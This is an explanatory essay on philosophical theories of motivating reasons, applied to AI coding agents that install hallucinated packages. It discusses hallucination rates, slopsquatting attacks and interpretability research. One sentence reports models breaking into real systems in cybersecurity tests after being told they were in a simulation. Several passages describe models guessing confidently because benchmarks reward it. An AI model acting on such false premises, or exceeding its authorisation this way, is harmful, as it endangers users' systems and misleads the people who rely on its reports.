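# Psychologism and non-psychologism about motivating reasons, applied to AI systems

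## What it means to act for a reason

When people act deliberately, they usually act for a reason. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining. Philosophers call the reason for which someone acts a motivating reason, but they disagree about what kind of thing it is. Psychologism is the view that it is a mental state of the agent, typically a belief paired with a desire, or a fact about such a state. On this view, the woman's reason is her belief that it is raining, together with her desire to stay dry. Non-psychologism is the view that her reason is typically what she believes, namely that it is raining. The two views can sound equivalent when she is right about the weather. The difference is clearer when she is wrong, because she still has the belief but what she believes is false. Software built on language models also acts on false premises, including some it has generated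 itself, so the same question applies to it.

The modern debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Davidson held that someone who acts intentionally has a "primary reason", which is a belief paired with a pro-attitude, his term for desires and other states that incline an agent towards an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), psychologism was dominant until about the end of the twentieth century, and only a minority of philosophers now hold it.

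### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

A person who asks for the reason behind an action may be asking for any of three things. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the action. A motivating reason is what the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the agent acted, whether or not the agent acted in the light of it.

The same consideration can both favour an action and move someone to do it. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce the tax, and it may also be a finance minister's reason for introducing it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of a corrupt minister who introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. There are good reasons for what she does, but the reason she acts on does not favour doing it, at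 least not for her as a minister.

Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues for distinguishing motivating reasons from explanatory reasons. Many writers treat the two as the same, since stating what a person acted on usually explains the action too. In one of Alvarez's examples, Fred gives a lot of money to charity, and the explanation may be that he is generous, but his generosity is not what he sees in favour of giving. In another, Angie did not go to a party because she forgot about it. Her forgetting explains her absence, but she had no motivating reason for staying away.

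For Alvarez, these are three roles that a reason can play, and a single fact can play all of them. A drop in temperature, for example, counts in favour of bringing tulips indoors, can be the reason for which a neighbour brings hers in, and can explain why tulips left outside have died. Other philosophers think that the kinds also differ in their nature, so that normative reasons are facts while motivating reasons are mental states. The labels are compatible with both views, but some definitions favour one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "motivating reason" only for a consideration in the light of which someone acts, which excludes desires, goals and emotions, and calls this usage somewhat stipulative. A supporter of psychologism could fairly complain that this definition settles half the dispute in advance. The phrase "the reason for which an agent acts" is more neutral.

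The standard illustration is Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife, Desdemona, after his officer Iago persuades him that she has been unfaithful. Even if infidelity could count in favour of a murder, Desdemona was faithful, so there was no normative reason of that sort. The fact that Othello believed she had been unfaithful explains the killing. This explanatory reason has to be a fact about his mind, because explanation is factive. An expression is factive if it applies truly only when the clause after it is true. Nobody can know that it is raining when it is dry, and nothing can have happened because Desdemona was unfaithful if she was not.

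Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is hard to account for because the consideration he acted on was false. If asked at the time, he would have said that she had been unfaithful. Philosophers call a case in which an agent acts on something it falsely believes an error case.

### Two meanings of "belief"

The statement that Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was his belief is ambiguous, as Alvarez (2018) explains in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*. "His belief" may mean his believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful, which is a matter of his psychology, or it may mean what he believes, namely that she has been unfaithful, which is an allegation about her conduct. Either could hold without the other, and in the play Othello believes her unfaithful although she never is. If both were reasons, they would be quite different ones, and Alvarez insists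 that the reason for which he kills her cannot be both.

Talk of desires has the same ambiguity, since "my desire" can mean my wanting an ice cream or the thing I want. In both cases the ambiguity is easy to miss because ordinary conversation rarely requires us to distinguish the two senses. *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons* (Hornsby 2007) gives two examples in which the distinction matters. A woman believes that somebody is constantly following her, and she calls the police. Asked for her reason, she would say that somebody is following her. She would not cite her own state of mind, and the police would be puzzled if she did. A man has the same belief but suspects that it is a symptom of paranoia, so he goes to a doctor. The fact that he has this belief is what favours his visit. His reason is therefore a fact about his own psychology, whereas hers, at least as she would give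 it, is about what somebody else is doing.

Both sides accept that people sometimes act as this man does. They disagree about ordinary cases like the woman's. According to psychologism, her reason is also her believing something, or the fact that she believes it, while non-psychologists say that her reason is what she believes. Some philosophers distinguish the state of believing from the fact that someone is in that state, but "psychologism" here covers both versions.

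The fact that people explain actions by citing beliefs does not establish psychologism. "Othello killed Desdemona because he believed she had been unfaithful" is true whether psychologism or non-psychologism is correct. The sentence gives an explanatory reason, and a fact about Othello's mind can explain what he did without being the reason he acted on. Psychologism needs a further argument to show that the explanatory reason and the motivating reason are the same.

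### Why error cases divide the views

Othello's reason is easy to identify under psychologism. It was his believing that Desdemona had been unfaithful, paired on Davidson's account with a pro-attitude such as the desire to defend his honour. Non-psychologists have to explain what, if anything, an agent's reason is when the belief is false, and they have given three main answers.

Factualism is the view that every reason is a fact. A factualist such as Alvarez says that Othello acted on an apparent reason, the falsehood that Desdemona had been unfaithful, which he treated as a reason. Propositionalism is the view that a motivating reason is a proposition the agent believes, whether true or false, so this false proposition was Othello's reason. The disjunctive view, which Hornsby defends, is that acting on a fact and acting on a mere belief involve two different kinds of reason. A speaker gives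 the first kind by stating a fact and the second by saying what the agent believes. Othello had only the second kind.

The pressure behind these answers is easiest to see in four claims, each of which sounds right when taken alone:

- Othello acted for a reason.
- His reason was what he believed.
- Reasons are facts.
- What he believed was not a fact.

These claims cannot all be true, and nobody disputes that Desdemona was innocent. Supporters of psychologism say that Othello's reason was his believing what he did, rather than what he believed. Factualists deny that he acted for a reason, although he thought he did. Propositionalists deny that reasons are always facts. Supporters of the disjunctive view say that "reason" covers two things here, only one of which has to be a fact.

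If Iago had told the truth and Othello had known it, the conflict would disappear. Othello's belief would have been true, and all three kinds of non-psychologist could have said that his reason was that Desdemona had been unfaithful. Only a supporter of psychologism would have named something else. So the rivals disagree with psychologism even when the premises are true, and also with one another when the premises are false.

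### An agent that installs a library

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), training fits the network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers then train the model further for particular purposes, and many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model's context is all the text it can refer to while generating a response. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the context to a working memory, separate from the training text. The context includes the model's own output, so a sentence it has just written is part of the input to whatever it writes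 next. A tool call is output in a fixed format that names an operation and supplies the details, such as a command to run on a computer. Other software, not the model, carries out the operation and adds the result to the context, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. The model then continues from there, often through many rounds. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools in this way, so that some of its outputs become actions.

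In an invented example, someone asks a coding agent to read the dates in a spreadsheet. The agent writes that a library (a package of ready-made code that programmers can download and reuse) called "datefold" reads dates from spreadsheets. It then issues a tool call with the command to install datefold, and the software around the model runs the command. The example has three versions, and the agent writes the same words and issues the same command in each.

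In the true case, datefold exists and does what the agent wrote that it does, and the model learned of it from the library's documentation, which was part of its training text. In the false case, no such library has ever existed. The name is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a language model produces as if it were true. The agent still issues the command, but the installation fails. In the lucky case, the model also made the name up, but a suitable library happens to have that name, so the installation succeeds and the user gets the dates.

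The false case is realistic. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the package names in the answers matched no package in the public registries at the time. Some of these names appeared in install commands and others in code that would load the package. Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it, and such agents may well do better, so the figures don't measure how often agents act on invented names.

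The lucky case is harder to find in this kind of data. Churilov counted a name as genuine if the package already existed when a model wrote it, so a lucky guess would be counted the same way as knowledge. The closest cases in the study are invented names that later became real. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, but the study doesn't establish that any of those packages did what the models had supposed.

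The lucky case matters, even if it is rare, because the agent's premise is true but the agent does not know it. Some philosophers hold that a person can act in the light of a fact only if she knows it. John Hyman gives the example of a gambler who bets heavily on a horse because of a hunch. The horse wins, but on Hyman's view the gambler was not guided by the fact that it would win. The agent in the lucky case is in much the same position.

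Two assumptions keep the example simple. The first is that the agent issued the command because of the premise it wrote about datefold, and that the choice had no other cause. With real models, this needs evidence. The second is that the agent believes what it wrote and wants the dates read, as literally as Othello believes Iago and wants to defend his honour. The seventh section covers whether language models believe or want anything, and the second assumption holds until then.

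On these assumptions, the false case has the same structure as Othello's. No library existed to give the agent a normative reason for the installation, and the fact that the agent believed in one explains why it issued the command. Its motivating reason is as disputed as Othello's. In the lucky case there is also a normative reason, because a suitable library exists and that counts in favour of installing it. The agent's premise matches that fact by chance, and the views differ on whether the agent acted for that reason.

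## How a language model comes to act on a false premise

In the false case, the error starts before the agent runs any command. The user wants the dates from a spreadsheet. The model's training text contained plenty of code for jobs like this, but the model has not reliably learned the name of a library that does it, and it still has to write something next. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and the software around it picks one, usually one of the most likely. Many real date libraries have "date" in their names, so "date" is a likely start, and "fold" is one of many endings that would look normal. The probabilities depend on what tends to follow the text so far. Unless a developer has connected a lookup tool, the model has no list of existing libraries to check the name against.

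Once the agent has written that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, that sentence is part of the context, along with the user's request. Nothing in the sentence marks the name as a guess. People who recommended a library in the training text usually went on to show how to install and use it, so the model is likely to do the same. One early error can lead to others in this way, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) lists such "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed.

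The agent then makes the tool call. In the programming language Python, the command would usually be "pip install datefold", which looks for that name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and installs whatever package has it. If nobody has registered the name, the command returns an error and, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out, no harm follows. The error enters the context, and the agent can try another library. But an attacker may have noticed that models tend to invent this name and registered it first, an attack known as slopsquatting. The command then installs the attacker's software. In that case, a package called datefold would exist, but the agent's premise would still be false, because the package would not do what the agent wrote that it does.

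The sentence about datefold came before the command, but that does not prove it caused the command. The same learned associations might have produced both, and the agent might have issued the command without writing the sentence. One way to test this is to change the name in the sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the command changes. Asking the agent to explain itself is less reliable, because a model's written reasoning often misrepresents the process that produced its output, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

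### Where false premises come from

The agent in the false case made up its premise. A false premise can also come from someone else or from a text the model misreads.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of invented packages, distinguishes two kinds of package hallucination. In the "natural" kind, the model produces a non-existent package that the prompt did not ask for. In the "induced" kind, the prompt asks for code that uses a non-existent package, and the model writes it. The false case would be induced if the user had misremembered a name and told the agent to install datefold. The agent would then be closer to Othello, who got his premise from Iago. The operator, who deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, can mislead it in the same way. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, some models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

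When a model misreads something, the correct information is already in its context. An agent might open documentation that says a library reads dates from text files, then write that the library reads them from spreadsheets. In a simpler example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", and not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

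Researchers often sort hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the model's input. *PackMonitor* (2026) classes invented packages as factuality errors. Misreadings of the input are faithfulness errors. A falsehood from the user fits this scheme less well, because an agent that accepts it is faithful to its input but wrong about the world. False premises from memory are not always inventions either, since a model can learn a mistake from its training text and repeat it. Any account of motivating reasons has to cover all of these error cases.

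### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace guessing to pretraining, when a model learns to match the patterns in a large body of text. They prove that pretraining should lead to errors even if every statement in that text is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. How often the model sorts statements wrongly then sets a minimum for how often it writes false ones:

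writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. So if a model cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject, it will often write falsehoods about it.

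A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that never saw the date in training cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, we should expect false answers about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

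Package names are less arbitrary than birthdays, because they partly follow conventions that a model can learn. In *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), models wrote commands to install packages for the programming language Go, whose package names are usually web addresses. More than half of the addresses they generated on GitHub, a code-sharing site, did not exist. With other addresses, the models had typically learned the regular part, naming a real site that hosts Go packages, but had trouble with the rest of the path, where they were guessing at arbitrary names.

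The mathematical argument applies to models that have been pretrained but not trained further. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them.

On an invented test of 100 questions, a model knows the answers to 60 and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores nothing, the model gets 60 points by declining the questions it cannot answer and an average of 64 by guessing, even though guessing adds about 36 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model would average 28 by guessing (60 + 4 − 36) and still get 60 by declining.

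Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then gains an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent, and at a threshold of 90 per cent a wrong answer loses nine points. But of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

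This is a good argument that developers who train for high scores have an incentive to produce models that guess, but it doesn't show how much of a particular model's guessing comes from that incentive. Measuring that would take an experiment, such as training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model that guesses may still have an internal signal that it lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built a simplified replacement for parts of the network from "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features promoted or suppressed others. To check the results, they strengthened or weakened features in the original model and observed how its output changed.

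Researchers tested a model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model completed the bare sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they posed the same thing as a user's question, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened their activation further.

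For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned these features down for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the features affect whether the model answers.

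The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations that happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, but it declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. The model seems to have recognised his name, and this was enough to stop it from declining, although it could not reliably recall what he had written.

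If something similar happens in coding agents, it could explain the false case. Spreadsheets and dates are familiar topics, and that familiarity could suppress the signal that the model doesn't know a suitable library. But Lindsey and colleagues did not test package names. They also had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

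Ferrando and colleagues, whose work Lindsey and colleagues cite, had already identified features for known and unknown entities and shown that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. Kalai and colleagues cite further evidence that a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answer is correct. These findings show that a model can hold usable information about its own ignorance and still produce a guess. We discuss whether any of these internal states is a belief in the seventh section.

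### How often models invent packages

Most later studies of invented packages build on one by Spracklen and colleagues (2024). As Churilov describes it, they had 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 generate 576,000 pieces of code from two sets of programming prompts. They then checked the package names against lists from the public Python and JavaScript registries. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent from open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81 per cent of them each appeared in only one model's output, which suggests that most were not errors copied from training text that all the models shared.

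GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of any model in that study, at 3.59 per cent. Churilov found rates of 3.6 to 5.0 per cent for five leading models in 2026. The two studies checked names against different records, so small differences mean little, but the best models do not seem to have improved much on this measure in about two years, though leading models now differ less from one another.

Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on their default settings and found that 24.7 per cent of the nearly 80,000 Python packages they named did not exist. One model with only 1.5 billion weights named 100,896 packages across the whole test, of which 48,330 did not exist. Retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the context before the model answers, lowered the Python rate to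 11.5 per cent.

These percentages depend on what the researchers count as an invention. Python comes with many built-in modules that are not in the public registry, and the rate of 24.7 per cent would have been 32.3 per cent if the researchers had counted these modules as inventions. Some real packages also have one name for installing and another for use in code. Programmers install "opencv-python", for example, but load it as "cv2", so someone checking carelessly could mistake a correct name for an invented one.

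The lucky case is harder to classify because definitions of hallucination differ. Churilov's count treats a lucky guess as genuine, but *Importing Phantoms* also counts a package as hallucinated if somebody first registered it after the model's training text ended, because the model cannot have learned about it. An earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala goes further. According to *Innovation* (2026), it does not define truth separately from the source text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The agent's sentence in the lucky case is a hallucination if researchers define the term by a statement's origin, but not if they define it by falsehood. Defining it by origin is closer to Hyman's requirement that the agent know the fact.

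Checking names against a registry would stop the false case, but the agent would still be ignorant. A registry can confirm that a package called datefold exists, but not that it reads dates from spreadsheets. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and three other researchers that trains models not to invent names, using the registry to decide which names are real. They acknowledge that if an attacker registered an invented name in advance, the method would treat it as real.

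Most of these figures are for names in generated code, not for actions. *Names Can Hurt* includes a small test with agents, but its main model, Llama 3.1 8B, is too small and old to provide much evidence about the agents people use in late 2026.

### Current rates on factual questions

For the newest models, the best figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 3,000 open-ended questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it gives a wrong answer overall.

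The October results in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November results from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company ran the Gemini models at their high reasoning setting and the others at maximum effort.

| Model | Developer | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
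| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Its rate of 11 per cent applies to the other 42 per cent, so it was wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 48. Combined with its rate of 50 per cent, this implies that it answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly and about 17 per cent wrongly. It gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

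Such large differences in rate between leading models suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But progress has not been steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate on an earlier set of questions fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

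The incentives may be improving. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination. In the invented test above, the model that guesses would get 6.4 of those 15 points, and the model that declines would get 11. The company also runs a test of legal agents in which graders check each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

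Error rates on factual questions don't measure how often an agent acts on a false premise, because an agent can often look things up first. But looking things up doesn't always help. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the original test, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. In doing so it already acts on a false premise, and the search results may never reveal the mistake.

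## The view that reasons are mental states

According to psychologism, the agent in the false case has an ordinary motivating reason, which consists of a desire and its belief in what it wrote about datefold. The modern form of the view comes from the 1963 paper that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### Davidson's primary reasons

Davidson argues that to give someone's reason is to show what they saw in the action. The agent must have a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believe that this action is of that kind. Pro-attitudes range from lifelong moral principles to sudden whims, and having one doesn't require judging the action worth doing. A man might have an urge all his life to drink a can of paint without once thinking it a good idea. The pro-attitude and the belief are both mental states, and together they are the primary reason, although people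 rarely mention both. If a man says he is biting his thumb at you because he wants to insult you, he doesn't need to add that he thinks this will insult you.

An action has a primary reason only under a description. The primary reason for an action A under a description d must consist of the agent's pro-attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that A, under d, has that property. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler.

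The same distinction applies to slopsquatting. The agent has a reason for its action under the description "installing datefold", but not under the description "installing an attacker's software".

Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the action. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise would help, but exercise only because he promised to keep a friend company. He had a reason to exercise, but it was not the reason why he exercised. Davidson thought that causation was the best available account of what it is to act because of a reason. The datefold example therefore needed the assumption that the agent's premise led to its command, since an agent could have a belief that would make a command sensible and still issue the command for some other reason.

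Critics replied that beliefs and desires are states, and that only events can be causes. But people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also have set off the collapse, and Davidson thought we can usually find such an event for actions too. For example, a driver signals a turn just after noticing it coming up.

Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson answered that a causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws behind human actions may be neurological or physical, and the laws behind an AI agent's command could likewise be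 about numerical activity in a network, without any mention of beliefs.

The states must not only cause the action but cause it "in the right way", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose software monitors a model's internal activity and runs the install command as soon as the relevant belief and desire appear, before the agent has issued any tool call. The two states would have caused the installation, but the agent would not have acted on them.

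### What moves the agent

Michael Smith used a similar picture in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to argue that motivating reasons are states. Stout, in *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?*, quotes the central passage. Smith argues that someone who has a motivating reason is in a state that could explain her action, so it is natural to think that the reason is psychologically real. He thinks normative reasons are different because they seem to be truths. A truth can count in favour of an action even when nobody has heard of it and so nobody can be moved by it.

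Cases of ignorance support a similar conclusion. If a suitable library exists but the agent has never come across it, its existence cannot be the agent's reason for anything. The agent must at least believe that the library exists, and some philosophers have inferred that this belief is the reason.

Neither argument shows that reasons are mental states. Stout points out that a reason could be psychologically real simply because the agent believes it, without itself being a belief. Non-psychologists can treat the believing as an enabling condition, something required before a consideration can motivate anyone. Oxygen is an enabling condition for a fire, but we don't usually say that a flat burned down because it contained oxygen.

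Turri argues in *The Ontology of Epistemic Reasons* that beliefs do not behave like enabling conditions. His subject is reasons for belief, but the argument would apply to action too. Oxygen enables a fire that destroys Belle's belongings, yet it would be odd to ask why there was oxygen in her apartment. By contrast, if someone expects Tiger Woods to sink a putt because Woods excels at putting, it is natural to ask why she believes that he excels at putting. This test is weaker than it seems, because "Why do you believe that?" is usually a request for evidence. A non-psychologist can therefore take the question to be about Woods's putting rather than the believer's mind.

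Turri's main argument is about what it takes to understand someone's reason. Barry seems to see a bear in his yard and, since he normally trusts his eyes, comes to believe that there is one. Once we know this, we understand his reason, whether or not there is a bear, and we could not understand it without knowing about his mental states. Turri infers that the states are the reason, because anything else would be superfluous. This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that Barry's reason must be a fact about a bear. But we can't describe Barry's experience without saying what it is an experience of, and we would not understand his reason without that either. So the argument doesn't settle whether his reason is his mental states or their contents.

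### The argument from error

People often give a reason by stating a fact, as in "You stepped on my toes." Davidson observes that this explains why I stepped on yours only if I believe it, while "the belief alone, true or false, explains my action." Other philosophers developed this thought into an argument for psychologism. Stout sets out a version of it about a woman, Sally, who runs because she thinks that a bear is chasing her. Applied to datefold, it has four steps:

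1. In the false case, the agent's reason is not that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, because there is no such library.
2. So in the false case, its reason can only be that it believes this.
3. Whether a belief is true makes no difference to the form of the explanation.
4. So in the true case, too, its reason is that it believes this.

The third step, a principle of Bernard Williams's, is plausible. The agent writes the same sentence and issues the same command in both cases, without consulting the registry in between. Turri appeals to a similar intuition about a person whose twin is the victim of an evil genius. The two have exactly the same experiences, although all of the twin's are deceptive, and they seem to hold their beliefs for the same reasons.

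Wiland (2003) argues in *Psychologism, Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* that the standard argument from this principle fails to establish psychologism. One problem is that the principle is about the form of an explanation, whereas the conclusion is about which reason the agent acts on. As Stout notes, Williams distinguished the two. In Williams's example, a man mixes petrol with tonic and drinks it, thinking the petrol is gin. Williams held that the man had no reason to drink it, although the explanation of his drinking has the same form as it would if the glass had held gin. So Williams accepted the third step without accepting the conclusion.

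To reach the conclusion, a supporter of psychologism needs the stronger premise that the truth of a belief never affects which reasons an agent acts on. Factualists and supporters of the disjunctive view deny this, so the supporter of psychologism has to argue for it.

The second step is also open to doubt, because the agent in the false case might have only an apparent reason, as factualists say, and no motivating reason at all. Propositionalists instead reject the first step, since they think a falsehood can be a reason. Even if every explanation of an action had to cite a belief, the belief might be only an explanatory reason, as non-psychologists say of Othello's. Non-psychologists still have to explain why the true and false cases seem so similar from the agent's side. In a later survey, *Psychologism and Anti-psychologism about Motivating Reasons*, Wiland takes the intermediate position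 that motivating reasons typically have a psychological element but are not purely psychological.

### What "because" expresses

When people explain their actions, they usually talk about the world. In an example from *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag 2024), Mary says, "I go to London because John is there." Non-psychologists often take such remarks as evidence that her reason is John's being in London. Freitag agrees that Mary is thinking about John and not about herself, but argues that her reason is her belief that he is there.

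Freitag compares Mary's remark with a scientific explanation. Suppose that Mary has been to a lecture on neurophysiology and says that she is going to London because certain neurons have fired. If she learned that they had not fired, she would still intend to go, and she would look for another explanation of her intention. But if she learned that John was not in London, she would drop the intention and unpack, rather than look for another explanation of it. Freitag concludes that in her original remark Mary expressed an intention and a belief, and used "because" to show that the intention rests on the belief, not to offer a theory about the intention.

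Partial doubts have a similar effect. Suppose seeing John is worth 10 units to Mary and the trip itself is worth −4, whether or not she finds him. If she is 90 per cent sure he is there, the expected value of going is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. If she hears that John has a double and her confidence drops to 50 per cent, the value falls to 1. If her confidence falls below 40 per cent, she should stay at home. Freitag thinks Mary's reason weakens along with her confidence, and that this is hard to explain if her reason is a fact or a proposition.

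Freitag also considers what other people say about Mary. Suppose John, who is in London, wants to lure her there and gets a friend to tell her that Joan is in London. Mary sets off to see Joan. An observer could truly say that Mary is going to London because John is there, although she doesn't know he is. John's presence is an explanatory reason for her trip but not her motivating reason, so we cannot infer someone's motivating reason from a true "because" sentence about them.

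This is a convincing account of the difference between giving a reason and explaining an action, but it supports psychologism less than Freitag suggests. He assumes that the reason Mary gives is whatever "because" links to her intention. A non-psychologist can accept that her intention depends on her belief and still say that her reason is what she believes. When she stops believing it, she can no longer act on that consideration, so she unpacks on this view too. Her doubts about John would also make the consideration move her less. Freitag's analysis therefore answers an argument against psychologism without showing that psychologism is true.

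His comparison suggests a test for an agent that writes, "I am installing datefold because it reads dates from spreadsheets." Suppose the agent then learns that datefold doesn't do this. If it drops the plan, it responds as Mary would. If it installs datefold anyway and offers a new justification, this is some evidence that its stated reason was not the reason it acted on.

### The state and the fact of being in it

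"Her reason is her belief" can mean that her reason is a mental state or the fact that she is in that state. Frei (2016), in *Acting on a Ground*, calls these views "State-Psychologism" and "Psychologistic Factualism". Some philosophers treat them as interchangeable. Stout quotes John Searle as saying that we can cite either the belief or the fact that one has it.

The difference matters because a state can begin at a particular moment and, according to Davidson, help to cause an action, while a fact can be something that the agent takes into account. In Stout's example, greed may move a man to act even though he does not act in the light of the fact that he is greedy. A belief could likewise move an agent to act without the agent considering the fact that it has the belief.

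The arguments for psychologism support different versions of it. The argument that a reason must be able to move the agent favours the version on which reasons are mental states, and Turri explicitly defends the view that they are mental states or events. The argument from error, set out above, instead supports the version on which a reason is the fact that the agent believes something.

Stout doubts that "Sally's belief" picks out any definite thing beyond these two. If she stops believing that a bear is chasing her and then starts again, he thinks our ordinary talk of beliefs leaves open whether she has had one belief or two. It is equally unclear how many beliefs an agent has if it loses its context and later writes the same sentence about datefold.

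### Thinking about the world

While Othello is deciding what to do, he thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about whether he believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against psychologism, because the considerations he responds to are alleged facts about his wife rather than states of his own mind.

Stout puts the objection in terms of rules. Sally is presumably following a rule such as "If a bear is chasing you, run." If her reason were the fact that she believes a bear is chasing her, her rule would have to be "If you think that a bear is chasing you, run." To follow that rule, she would first have to find out what she thinks, when she ought to be finding out whether there is a bear.

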